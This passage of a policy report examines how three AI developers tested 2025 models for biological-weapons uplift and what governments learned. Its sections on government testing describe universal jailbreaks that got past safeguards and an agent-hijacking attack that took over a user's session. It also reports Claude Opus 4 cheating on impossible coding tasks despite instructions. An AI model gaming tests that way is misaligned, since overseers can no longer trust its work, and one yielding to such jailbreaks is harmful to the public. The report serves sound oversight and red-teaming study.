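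That score is not conclusive on its own, because it was the best of five attempts and an attacker without expert knowledge might not be able to tell which attempt was right. For the same reason, Anthropic preferred the average score on a different biology test in the card. The improvement over earlier models also came mainly from designing molecular sequences, so it is weaker evidence that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. Still, a result above Anthropic's own rule-in mark makes it harder to describe the new protections as purely optional.

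The findings from the specialists' conversations were consistent with those from the virology tasks. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience tested both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of the model. They found that the model increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but that its mistakes would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

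On the knowledge questions, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33, one fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Anthropic considered these scores unreliable because humans had graded the answers. The virology questions with images could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, since even the previous model had scored above the expert average.

Anthropic used the same set of tests to clear Claude Sonnet 4 for release under the ASL-2 Standard. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules call for more evaluation. But it gave participants less uplift in the trial, and Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

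Anthropic also had to establish that Claude Opus 4 did not need protections beyond ASL-3, whose next threshold is substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A bioengineering expert spent two days questioning helpful-only snapshots about weapons design and thought the model unlikely to help experts enough to cause substantial concern. On questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the level that would have raised concern. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from the threshold.

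Anthropic later corrected the system card, but none of the changes it listed affect the biological results. On 16 July 2025, it fixed some formatting and added a footnote to the chapter on the model's possible welfare, linking to outside posts about a behaviour described there. On 2 September, it corrected figures for a test of whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks. The reported rate at which Claude Opus 4 cheated after being told not to rose from 5% to 19%.

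### What Anthropic said about government testing in May

In the card's short section on outside assessments, Anthropic reports that the US AI Safety Institute (as CAISI was then called) and UK AISI jointly tested Claude Opus 4's capabilities before its release. Each institute made its own assessment of potential catastrophic risks in CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities (what the model can do without human direction).

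Anthropic's account leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge how well informed the two governments were. Anthropic does not date the tests, describe the methods, or report the institutes' findings. It also does not say whether the institutes had a helpful-only model or how close their version was to the released one.

It also isn't certain that both institutes tested biology. It would be surprising if neither had, since CBRN includes biology and that was the field that worried Anthropic most. But when the institutes tested an earlier Claude model in 2024, only the American one published biological results. Anthropic also says in the card that it runs no chemical evaluations of its own and relies partly on analysis by the two institutes, so an institute could have contributed to the CBRN assessment through chemistry alone.

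Anthropic added that the institutes "will also receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report", which is the card's most important statement on whether governments learned of the company's findings. As Anthropic describes its policy, a capability report contains the findings of the assessment, an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold, and a recommendation on whether to deploy it. Anthropic could not make that argument to its own satisfaction for Claude Opus 4. An official who received the report would have seen the test scores, including those of snapshots that the public card leaves out, and would probably have seen why Anthropic could not make the argument.

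However, the sentence states an intention, which implies that the institutes had not yet received the final report when Anthropic published the card. The 2 September edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published more than three months after the May edition, has the same wording. Anthropic may have left the passage unchanged simply because its corrections concerned other matters, but neither edition confirms that the institutes received the report.

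Another passage suggests the institutes may have had the information earlier. Anthropic leaves some CBRN thresholds and results out of the public card because they are sensitive, but says it shares its "complete assessment" with its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment evaluation partners. The two institutes tested the model before deployment, so they seem to be among those partners. If so, they also received the withheld biological results. But Anthropic is describing a general practice and doesn't name the partners or give a date, so the passage supports the claim that governments received the findings but doesn't prove it.

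Anthropic had a separate arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Since February 2024, the NNSA had evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, giving the company only high-level results to protect secret information. Anthropic does not describe any biological testing under this arrangement. However, the company already had a formal channel to a second US agency, through which it could have sent a notice about biological risk.

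Anthropic says little about governments in the other documents from May. The main text of its report on activating the protections credits Deloitte, SecureBio and a meeting of experts organised by the Frontier Model Forum, but does not mention that a government institute had tested the model.

### The account of September 2025

Anthropic gave a much fuller account of its work with the institutes on 12 September, almost four months after the release. Its post *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary relationship that began with consultations and grew into continuing access to the company's systems at various stages of development. It reports that each institute tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, "on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1", before deployment.

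Most of the post is about safeguards. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work reliably across many dangerous requests. They found several weaknesses, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic says it patched some and rebuilt part of the system's architecture in response to one attack. It also credits the institutes with useful advice on what evidence to require, how to monitor a released model and how to respond quickly to new attacks.

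Anthropic gave the testers unusually deep access to make their attacks more effective. They received early versions of the classifiers, details of how the safeguards fit together, records of known vulnerabilities, and the company's detailed rules on prohibited content. They could also see the scores that the classifiers assigned to their attempts, so they could judge how close an attack had come to working. Anthropic and the testers communicated daily at critical stages.

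Two items on the list matter more for the question of biological risk.

The first is access to models at every level of protection, from no safeguards to all of them. Anthropic explains that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. It says that with helpful-only versions they could also judge precisely how harmful an answer was and do "capability benchmarking", which is the post's only reference to measuring what a model can do. An institute with a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 could have tested the model's biological capability directly, but Anthropic does not say whether either institute did so, or which models it supplied in this form.

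The second is the institutes' access to "safeguards reports", which Anthropic's policy requires when the company assesses whether its protections meet the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic published a redacted version of its deployment report. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers models that have crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and models for which the company has not ruled this out. Anyone who received it and knew it applied to Claude Opus 4 would have understood that Anthropic was treating the model as potentially above its biological threshold. The September post does not specify which safeguards reports the institutes received, or whether they were the full internal versions or arrived before 22 May.

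| What Anthropic reported | What it concerns | When it happened, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes assessed Claude Opus 4 for CBRN and other catastrophic risks | Capability | Before release |
| Both institutes would receive the capabilities report | Capability | After the card was written |
| Pre-deployment partners receive the complete CBRN assessment | Capability | No date |
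| Both institutes tested versions of the classifiers | Safeguards | Before and after release |
| Both institutes received safeguards reports and details of the defences | Safeguards | No date |
| Both institutes received unprotected and helpful-only versions | Mainly safeguards, with some use for capability | No date |

The May and September accounts are compatible, and together they make it very likely that staff at both institutes knew of Anthropic's concern before the public did. The classifiers were the central part of the ASL-3 deployment protections, and at launch they blocked only material related to biological weapons. Testers who attacked them on an unreleased Claude Opus 4 almost certainly understood their purpose. But they might not have known whether Anthropic had already decided to activate ASL-3, or whether its tests had left it unable to clear the model. As far as they knew,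 the company might have been testing a defence intended for a later model, as it had when it trialled the same kind of classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic is the only source for this account. The company had an interest in presenting its relations with the institutes as close and productive, and the September post is partly an argument that other developers should work with them too. But both institutes could easily have contradicted a false claim about their own work, so Anthropic probably did not invent the testing. Its description of how much the institutes learned is harder for outsiders to check.

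### Whether the promise of notice applied

Anthropic promised to give notice if a model "requires" more protection than the ASL-2 Standard. Because it activated ASL-3 as a precaution, whether the promise applied depends on whether "requires" covers only models confirmed to need more protection or also those given it as a precaution.

The case against a duty to notify relies on how Anthropic described its decision. In the card, Anthropic called the activation a "precautionary, provisional action", and in its report on the activation it wrote that it was still evaluating whether ASL-3 was "truly necessary". It had also decided to strengthen its protections after Claude Sonnet 3.7, before it could know how the finished Claude Opus 4 would perform. On this view, a company that voluntarily protects a model more than its rules require has not found that the model needs the protection. If every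 such step required a notice, developers would take on an extra duty by being careful.

The policy gives some support for this view. Anthropic writes, in the footnote that allows for a long period of doubt about a model, that it may "choose to implement" the stronger safeguards, which suggests that they are optional.

The case for a duty begins with the main-text rule that the footnote qualifies. If Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has passed the threshold, it must treat the model as if it had. It must then upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards and confirm through a further assessment that the model does not need ASL-4. Anthropic did both for Claude Opus 4. The footnote gives the company's reason for applying the safeguards when it is in doubt, and it would be odd to read it as making the rule optional.

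The policy's conditions for release strengthen the case. Anthropic may deploy a model if its capabilities are far enough from the thresholds that ASL-2 is appropriate. It may also deploy a model that has passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and the model is far enough from the next threshold. The policy has no separate category for a model whose status is unknown. Anthropic said it could not place Claude Opus 4 in the first category, so under its own rules it could release the model only by treating it as part of the second.

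Anthropic did not have to deploy the model in May. Because it released the model before determining whether it was safe under ASL-2, its policy required the stronger protections for as long as the doubt lasted. This counts against a possible defense of the narrower reading, that the rule about failing to show safety did not yet apply because Anthropic had not finished its assessment. The company explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold.

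Anthropic's language at release also fits the broader reading. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it is "required" to apply a higher standard if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. The system card's chapter on these evaluations opens with "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard", where RSP stands for the Responsible Scaling Policy. In an earlier chapter, however, Anthropic says it has not determined whether the model needs ASL-3. These statements would contradict each other if "required" meant that the model's actual capabilities made the safeguards necessary. They are consistent if the policy required the safeguards because Anthropic had not yet settled that question.

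The narrower reading would be right if Anthropic had added the ASL-3 protections to Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because running both models the same way was simpler. Anthropic had cleared that model for ASL-2, so the policy would not have required the protections and no notice would have been due. Claude Opus 4 was different because Anthropic had tried to clear it for ASL-2 and could not.

The broader reading is therefore considerably stronger, and Anthropic most likely owed the US government a notice. The narrower reading has some basis, since it accepts the company's public description of the decision, and the policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer decide questions of interpretation. But it gives that description more weight than the rules under which Anthropic made the decision. It would also mean that the government received no notice under the clause while there was serious doubt about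 a model already in public use.

### Whether Anthropic gave notice

Anthropic's announcement of 22 May does not report that the company gave notice under this clause. Neither does the main text of its report on the activation, the system card's account of the release decision and the CBRN tests, or the September 2025 post. None of these names an official or agency that the company told of its decision, or gives a date when it told one.

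The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that Anthropic sent no notice, since the clause does not require the company to publish one. Anthropic could also have recorded a notice elsewhere, such as in material for the outside compliance review it had promised to commission. But it had some reason to mention a notice if it had given one, because a sentence about keeping its promise would have fit in either the card's section on outside assessments or its later post about cooperating with the two institutes.

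Anthropic may also have kept the promise without sending a separate letter, since any form of notice to the American institute would satisfy the clause. If Anthropic sent the institute the capabilities report, as it said it would, the institute received the evidence for the decision and probably an explicit statement that the company could not rule out CBRN-3. The safeguards report would have conveyed much the same conclusion. Either document would count as formal notice if it stated that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as having reached the threshold, even if nobody at the company considered it one. Sending the documents only to UK AISI would not have satisfied the clause.

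Pre-deployment testing alone would not show that governments were informed, so the strongest evidence is the promised delivery of the capabilities report. A dated confirmation of the delivery from Anthropic or the recipient would largely settle whether Anthropic kept its promise.

### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic published the system card addendum for the model's successor, Claude Opus 4.1, on 5 August 2025, less than eleven weeks after it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's September post, CAISI and UK AISI tested the safeguard classifiers on both models before deployment. The post does not say that either body measured the biological capability of Claude Opus 4.1, or that Anthropic told any government what it had concluded about the model's risk level.

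The notice clause refers to individual models, so read literally, it would require a separate notice for each new model that needed ASL-3. A government that already knew about Claude Opus 4 would learn less from a second notice, unless the newer model's test results had changed. But it would still need that notice to know which publicly available models Anthropic had been unable to clear.

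## July and August 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High biological capability

OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's policy, contained no promise to notify a government about a High model. Officials therefore relied on what OpenAI chose to publish or tell them about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and on what the two institutes found in their own tests. The first public sign came a month before either release.

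### The warning of June 2025

On 18 June 2025, 29 days before it released ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) says that such models could help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats, and that the need for laboratories and sensitive materials is a barrier but not an absolute one. OpenAI had already put early versions of its new protections on o3, a reasoning model that it rated below High. It promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had reduced the risks enough. *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (Axios, 2025) quotes an OpenAI representative as saying the company needed "near perfection", with human reviewers quick to catch any harmful use that automated detection missed.

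OpenAI also said it was continuing to "partner closely" with CAISI and UK AISI, and that it had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, to study how AI could be used in wet labs, where scientists handle biological materials. It planned a biodefence summit in July where selected government researchers and non-governmental organisations would discuss dual-use risks and how OpenAI's models could speed up defensive research.

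The post gave only a general advance warning. An official who read it in June would have learned that a High model was coming, but not which model it would be, when OpenAI planned to release it or what the tests showed. The official could have asked OpenAI for those details. The post was also not formal notice, since OpenAI addressed it to the public and made no claim about the status of any particular model.

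According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, UK AISI had been trying to get past the company's biological safeguards since May, so its testers probably learned little from the June post. A health ministry or an agency that would respond to a biological attack may have had no other source for the warning. OpenAI could have told officials more at the summit, but neither the September post nor the two system cards mention that event, so they do not show whether officials heard about ChatGPT Agent there or whether the summit came before the release.

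### What the tests of ChatGPT Agent found

ChatGPT Agent belongs to the same family as o3. Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a helpful-only version for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, they found that it performed about as well as o3 on biology tasks that gained little from searching, and better on tasks that gained a lot. Its advantage came largely from its ability to search the web and combine information from many sources. The testers thought this ability gave it some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

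The clearest improvement was on World-Class Biology, a very hard benchmark that SecureBio built with experienced biologists as a harmless stand-in for dangerous tasks. SecureBio picked ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

SecureBio had picked questions that suited the agent and that o3 tended to fail, so the result does not measure how much better the agent was at biology in general. It does support the narrower claim that searching let the agent answer questions that o3 could not. On another SecureBio test, the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent failed the 15 questions that o3 also tended to fail. It scored below o3 on two other tests, but those scores may understate its ability because the product seemed to have changed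 during testing and had begun to answer after one short step of reasoning.

| Test | Standard of comparison | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology: ten questions that need a literature search | o3 averaged 1.5 correct | 4 correct |
| Virology Capabilities Test: 15 hard questions | o3 right in at most 3 of 10 runs | Failed them |
| ProtocolQA: 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Best of the models, but below both |
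| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
| 350 virology questions with images | Average human 40% | Above it, but no better than earlier models |

The comparison with experts on ProtocolQA shows how much these results depend on the details of a test. OpenAI gave models published laboratory protocols with serious errors added and asked them to explain how to fix them. The human baseline came from 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. In an earlier system card, OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median expert. It later lowered that score after doing more to stop models from finding the answers online, and no model then reached the median. A government that received only the earlier figure could have concluded that OpenAI's models already outperformed typical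 experts at this task.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. Its answers were close to a specialist's when they asked for knowledge or troubleshooting. It did worse when it had to use software tools to carry out a task, partly because of technical faults.

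The experts expected the model to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, since they already had laboratory experience and could judge its answers. Less experienced users, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still need practical skills. The model also made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. But the experts thought a persistent, resourceful novice could be a real threat. OpenAI's definition of High concerns novices, whereas most of the help the experts described was for people with more experience.

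Signature Science, a national security and life sciences firm, examined whether the model could help design new biological threats. Its experts found that the model summarised published work well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

OpenAI ran an experiment with novices, but it tested ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards on. A contractor recruited people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous agents. Participants could use search engines for both quizzes and ChatGPT Agent for only one. With ChatGPT Agent, the average score was higher on one topic (50.5% versus 44.7%) and slightly lower on the other (36.9% versus 37.8%). OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect (0.6 standard deviations) and found no sign of one that size.

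The study could have missed a smaller effect. More importantly, participants used a model that OpenAI had trained to withhold this information, so their scores do not show how much an unprotected version would have helped them. OpenAI published nothing comparable to Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial, which used an unprotected Claude. In June, OpenAI had said it was still investing in laboratory studies with novices.

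### Why OpenAI chose High

None of these results met a threshold that OpenAI had published in advance. OpenAI relied instead on its argument that small gains add up when earlier models were already close to High.

The reasoning is sound, because a company that compares each new model only with the previous one, and reacts only to large jumps, could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one without ever reacting. But OpenAI did not say how much its models' capabilities had increased in total, or how much more they would have to increase before it considered the threshold definitely crossed. Outsiders therefore cannot check why the company began treating its models as High capability with ChatGPT Agent and not with o3 a few months earlier.

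No single test score decided the matter, so there was no obvious moment to notify a government, and a rule requiring notice after a certain score would not have worked. The identifiable event is the recommendation by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to treat the release as High, but OpenAI did not publish its date. Officials could have had two weeks' notice if the group made the recommendation in early July, but almost none if it did so the day before the release.

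*Risky Business*, a paper by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), presents OpenAI's decision to apply the High classification without definitive evidence as a good example for other developers. NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. A company that waited for proof would have had to release the model first and add the protections later, or delay the release until it had run much longer studies.

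### The weaker case for GPT-5

Three weeks later OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking as High, with less evidence of any increase in capability. OpenAI wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High, and that the decision was mainly to prepare the organisation for future updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio's scores are consistent with that explanation. The group ran each test ten times on a version of gpt-5-thinking dated 13 July.

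| SecureBio test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Same test, text only | 44.8% | 46.0% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | – |

The new model did slightly better than o3 on two of the five and slightly worse on three. SecureBio also compared helpful-only versions of both models on longer tasks and in manual testing, and found them broadly similar. OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols that scientists had carried out themselves, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point. On the older test of tacit knowledge, o3 still had the highest score of any OpenAI model.

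OpenAI had rated o3 below High in June, and gpt-5-thinking would probably have received the same rating based on test scores alone. Either the company had become more cautious about the whole group of models, or it wanted its main product to have the protections it had just built for ChatGPT Agent. Both motives fit its statement about readiness, and neither implies that GPT-5 was more dangerous than the model it replaced.

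An official told only that GPT-5 had been classified as High could therefore have wrongly concluded that it posed a new danger. OpenAI published the reason for the classification in the system card on the day of the release. GPT-5 was still more important to regulators than its scores suggest, because it was the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. OpenAI admitted that it can be hard to tell whether a developer or one of that developer's customers is seeking dangerous information.

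The dates in the card also limit how early a government could have seen the final evidence. The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking that SecureBio tested was dated 26 July, so officials would have had at most 12 days before the release to get SecureBio's findings on that version and respond to them.

### UK AISI and the biological safeguards

OpenAI gave its fullest account of government testing in a post on 12 September, the same day Anthropic published its own. OpenAI describes a collaboration with UK AISI that began in May and ran through both releases. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its defences in response, and UK AISI resumed testing.

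UK AISI's staff combined experience in attacking AI systems with knowledge of biosecurity, and OpenAI gave them much more than an ordinary user would have. They had:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- helpful-only versions of models
- the internal policy on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitor, a separate model that checks conversations for dangerous content

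OpenAI also turned off some defences so the testers could examine the others one at a time, and disabled the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws were in OpenAI's configuration of the product, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. In response to the reports, OpenAI fixed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

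In the ChatGPT Agent system card, OpenAI reports four rounds of testing, which began on o3 with an older set of protections. UK AISI apparently found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and wrote that it would share the updated system for further testing. That wording suggests that UK AISI had not yet tested the final patches when the model came out.

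UK AISI found several ways around GPT-5's own refusals, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the dangerous answers that resulted. One jailbreak, however, got past every layer of protection. OpenAI describes it in the system card as "being patched", so the fix may have been unfinished at release. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

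The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* questions how reassuring this kind of testing is. OpenAI reported that training alone stopped bad answers to 88% and 97% of the prompts in two test sets, and that the monitor caught 84% of dangerous content in a third. The post argues that skilled attackers may do better than those figures imply. It also points out that after OpenAI fixed the flaws testers had found, nobody could say how hard the next one would be to find.

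The September account answers part of this objection. In it, OpenAI says UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, and that by the end of the period universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This evidence is useful, but it comes through OpenAI, whose product the institute was judging, and it concerns only the safeguards.

### CAISI's two kinds of access

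OpenAI's accounts of the work done by CAISI, the American institute, differ. In the September post, OpenAI describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent as product security. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and then attacked the released product. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

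CAISI first thought OpenAI's other defences made these flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. The work was valuable, but CAISI would have learned nothing from it about whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

The ChatGPT Agent system card also describes biology testing, which the post leaves out. OpenAI says it gave both institutes early access to prototypes so that they could test its safeguards in biology. CAISI therefore at least had the chance to do biological work on the model before its release. OpenAI selected the questions, and the institutes checked whether they could get forbidden answers to them. The detailed findings in the card appear to be UK AISI's, and OpenAI attributes none of them to CAISI by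 name.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI writes that it gave CAISI and UK AISI early access to gpt-5-thinking, with CAISI's access under "a newly signed, updated agreement" covering evaluations before and after deployment. Both institutes "conducted evaluations of the model's cyber and biological and chemical capabilities", along with its safeguards. This is the only place in the two cards and the September post where OpenAI specifically says that governments measured the biological capability of either model.

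OpenAI amended that card in April 2026 to add a chapter on the model's written reasoning. It dated the new chapter but not the passage on government testing, so the passage probably dates from the release. If so, its past tense means that both institutes had done at least some of their testing before the public could use the model. The mention of a new agreement is also plausible, because NIST wrote in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

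| What OpenAI reported | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on biological safeguards | Four rounds; seven universal attacks | Several jailbreaks, one past every layer |
| UK AISI on biological capability | Nothing reported | Evaluated; no results given |
| CAISI on biological safeguards | Early access for this purpose; no findings attributed to it | Evaluated; no results given |
| CAISI on biological capability | Nothing reported | Evaluated; no results given |
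| CAISI on product security | Two vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed | Nothing reported |

### The missing capability results

In September, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with CAISI for more than a year to evaluate its models in cyber, chemical, biological and other fields. That work produced a public joint report on o1 in December 2024. But OpenAI did not report any government findings on the biological capability of ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 in the September post or in either system card, or say whether the institutes agreed with its assessment.

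The sensitivity of biological results may partly explain why the card mentions the institutes' evaluations of GPT-5 without reporting what they found. But OpenAI printed SecureBio's scores to a tenth of a percentage point in the same card, so it could presumably have published a similar table, or a general conclusion, for the government tests. The institutes may have wanted to control how their findings appeared, or may have asked OpenAI to leave them out. They may also have still been analysing the results when OpenAI finished the card.

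The September post is weaker evidence than the cards of what the institutes did. OpenAI presented it as a set of examples of better security, and a capability result would not have fitted that theme. Its description of CAISI's product-security work therefore does not show that CAISI did no biological testing. According to the GPT-5 card, CAISI did some biological testing of that model. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI has reported only that CAISI could test the biological safeguards.

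UK AISI had the means to measure capability because it had helpful-only models. But OpenAI links that access to the search for jailbreaks, and a tester using a model without refusals to study the monitor around it may never compare the model's answers with what a novice could find elsewhere. Biosecurity specialists who spent weeks reading such answers probably formed an opinion of how dangerous the answers were. It is not known whether they wrote that opinion down or passed it to anyone in the British government.

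The layout of the cards also suggests that government findings played little part in OpenAI's decisions. In each card's chapter on capabilities, OpenAI lists the evidence for treating the model as High and credits SecureBio by name. It describes government testing later, in the chapter on safeguards. The institutes' results may still have reached the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI does not cite them among its reasons.

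### Whether OpenAI gave formal notice

OpenAI does not mention in either card or in the September post that it notified any government that ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 had reached High or was being treated as High. The only notice to public authorities that the cards describe is that OpenAI may, in extreme cases, notify law enforcement about a user who tries to make a biological threat.

This silence is only weak evidence that OpenAI gave no notice. The company had a motive to mention any notice it gave, since the September post was meant to show how closely it worked with allied governments. But it also had an unusually easy way to give notice while leaving no public record. At a meeting with UK AISI in June or July, an OpenAI employee could have told the testers that the company would treat the next release as High, which would have counted as formal notice.

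UK AISI's testers very likely worked out that OpenAI would soon treat a model as High. They had been attacking biological safeguards since May, they had OpenAI's policy on biological misuse, and from 18 June they could read the company's forecast. They could not have inferred with confidence which model would be the first. OpenAI had begun the testing on o3, which it rated below High, so the new safeguards on a model did not by themselves show how the company had classified it.

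OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report must have made clear that the company was treating the release as High, because it informed the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the protections were sufficient for a High model. Any government body that received a copy would therefore have known. OpenAI says it gave UK AISI non-public details of the safeguards, but does not say that it shared this report or a full set of capability results. Anthropic's record is somewhat better here, because it wrote in May that both institutes would receive its capabilities report.

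The institutes would have learned less from a separate notice about GPT-5 by August, because OpenAI had publicly classified ChatGPT Agent as High on 17 July and officials could expect its next flagship model to be classified the same way. They would still have needed OpenAI to tell them that the scores had barely changed since o3.

### An EU filing for GPT-5

OpenAI almost certainly had to notify the European Commission of GPT-5, the only one of the four models released after the EU's notification duty began to apply. OpenAI mentions no notification in the GPT-5 card or the September post, and there is no public confirmation that it filed one, although it could have done so without announcing it.

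OpenAI may also have sent the AI Office less than a full report at first. According to *EU AI Act general purpose AI code of practice*, a note from the law firm Bristows, the office did not intend to treat signatories of the code as having broken their commitments if they could not carry them all out at once. It asked developers who expected difficulties, particularly with models that pose systemic risk, to explain how and when they would comply. OpenAI could therefore have sent a timetable in August, with no information about biological risk, and the full Model Report, with its section on that risk, some time later.

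Other European paperwork for GPT-5 may have been late. *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, a web article, cites an August 2025 report by the news site Euractiv that the model seemed to lack the required summary of its training data and a copyright policy. This evidence is second-hand, and the documents are not about biological risk. Journalists could notice that the training summary was missing because the act requires developers to publish it, but they could not check in a similar way whether the AI Office had received a confidential report on biological risk.

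### Later models

In September 2025 OpenAI described UK AISI's biological work as ongoing and not tied to any one launch. The institute may therefore have tested the safeguards on OpenAI's later 2025 models without a separate announcement for each. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for *GPT-5.5* has a heading for UK AISI's testing of cyber safeguards, but its heading for the testing of biological safeguards names no government body.

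## August 2025: Google DeepMind reports an early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind published less about government involvement than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, dated 1 August 2025, explains why the company was treating the model as a possible CBRN risk but does not mention any government. The remaining evidence of what officials knew comes from the company's description of its outside testers and from Google's later statements about other models.

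### What Google DeepMind concluded

Google DeepMind ran its full set of safety evaluations on Deep Think because the model differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had tested before. It concluded that Deep Think had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to be at the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, but said it needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the level itself. It concluded that the model had not reached the other six critical capability levels it assessed, which covered cybersecurity, AI research and deception.

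Biology most likely set off the alert, because it is the only field covered by both the multiple-choice tests (biology and chemistry) and the open-ended questions (biological, radiological and nuclear threats). The card does not establish this, since the alert applies to CBRN as a whole and Google DeepMind withheld its threat models.

### The evidence behind the alert

Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on multiple-choice questions. Google DeepMind used an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, three parts of a laboratory biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, and a set of biology and chemistry questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It ran each benchmark 100 times and shuffled the answer choices so that luck or a preference for one answer position would not distort the scores. Like Anthropic's rule-out tests, these benchmarks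 are informative mainly when a model does badly.

Specialists also graded the model's answers to open-ended questions about steps in an attack. The questions ranged from ones a layperson might ask to ones that would challenge someone with a doctorate and years of experience. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than earlier models' answers to the same prompts. In some fields they were precise and realistic enough that someone might be able to act on them. But the model did not consistently help with all the steps where an attacker is most likely to get stuck.

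Google DeepMind said it declared the alert mainly because of an expert red-teaming exercise and the model's general capabilities. In the exercise, eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific scenarios covering everything that an actor with few resources would need for an attack. Google DeepMind then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the model would save. The experts differed on the chance of success without the model, but they estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

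A model can give substantial help with some steps of an attack while it remains unclear whether the model has reached the CCL, because an attacker who gets expert help with three steps may still fail at the fourth. Google DeepMind added that real attacks are prone to failure and require restricted materials and specialised skills.

This evidence is harder to check than what Anthropic and OpenAI published. Anthropic tried to measure uplift by comparing people who planned an attack with and without its model, whereas Google DeepMind asked experts to estimate it. Google DeepMind did not say what result would have counted as reaching the alert threshold. It also did not publish the estimates, so readers cannot tell whether most of the fifteen experts were worried or only a few. A government institute with the individual answers could have judged this for itself, so the card would have been a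 poor substitute for the underlying results.

Google DeepMind also reported results from its outside testers, who chose their own methods. The testers had found that earlier Gemini models could not turn their CBRN knowledge into complete, error-free protocols. They found that Deep Think was better at planning and sometimes gave specific help that a user could act on. It still made mistakes that only an expert would notice, which limits its value to a novice. These results were interim, so the outside testing was unfinished when the model was released to the public.

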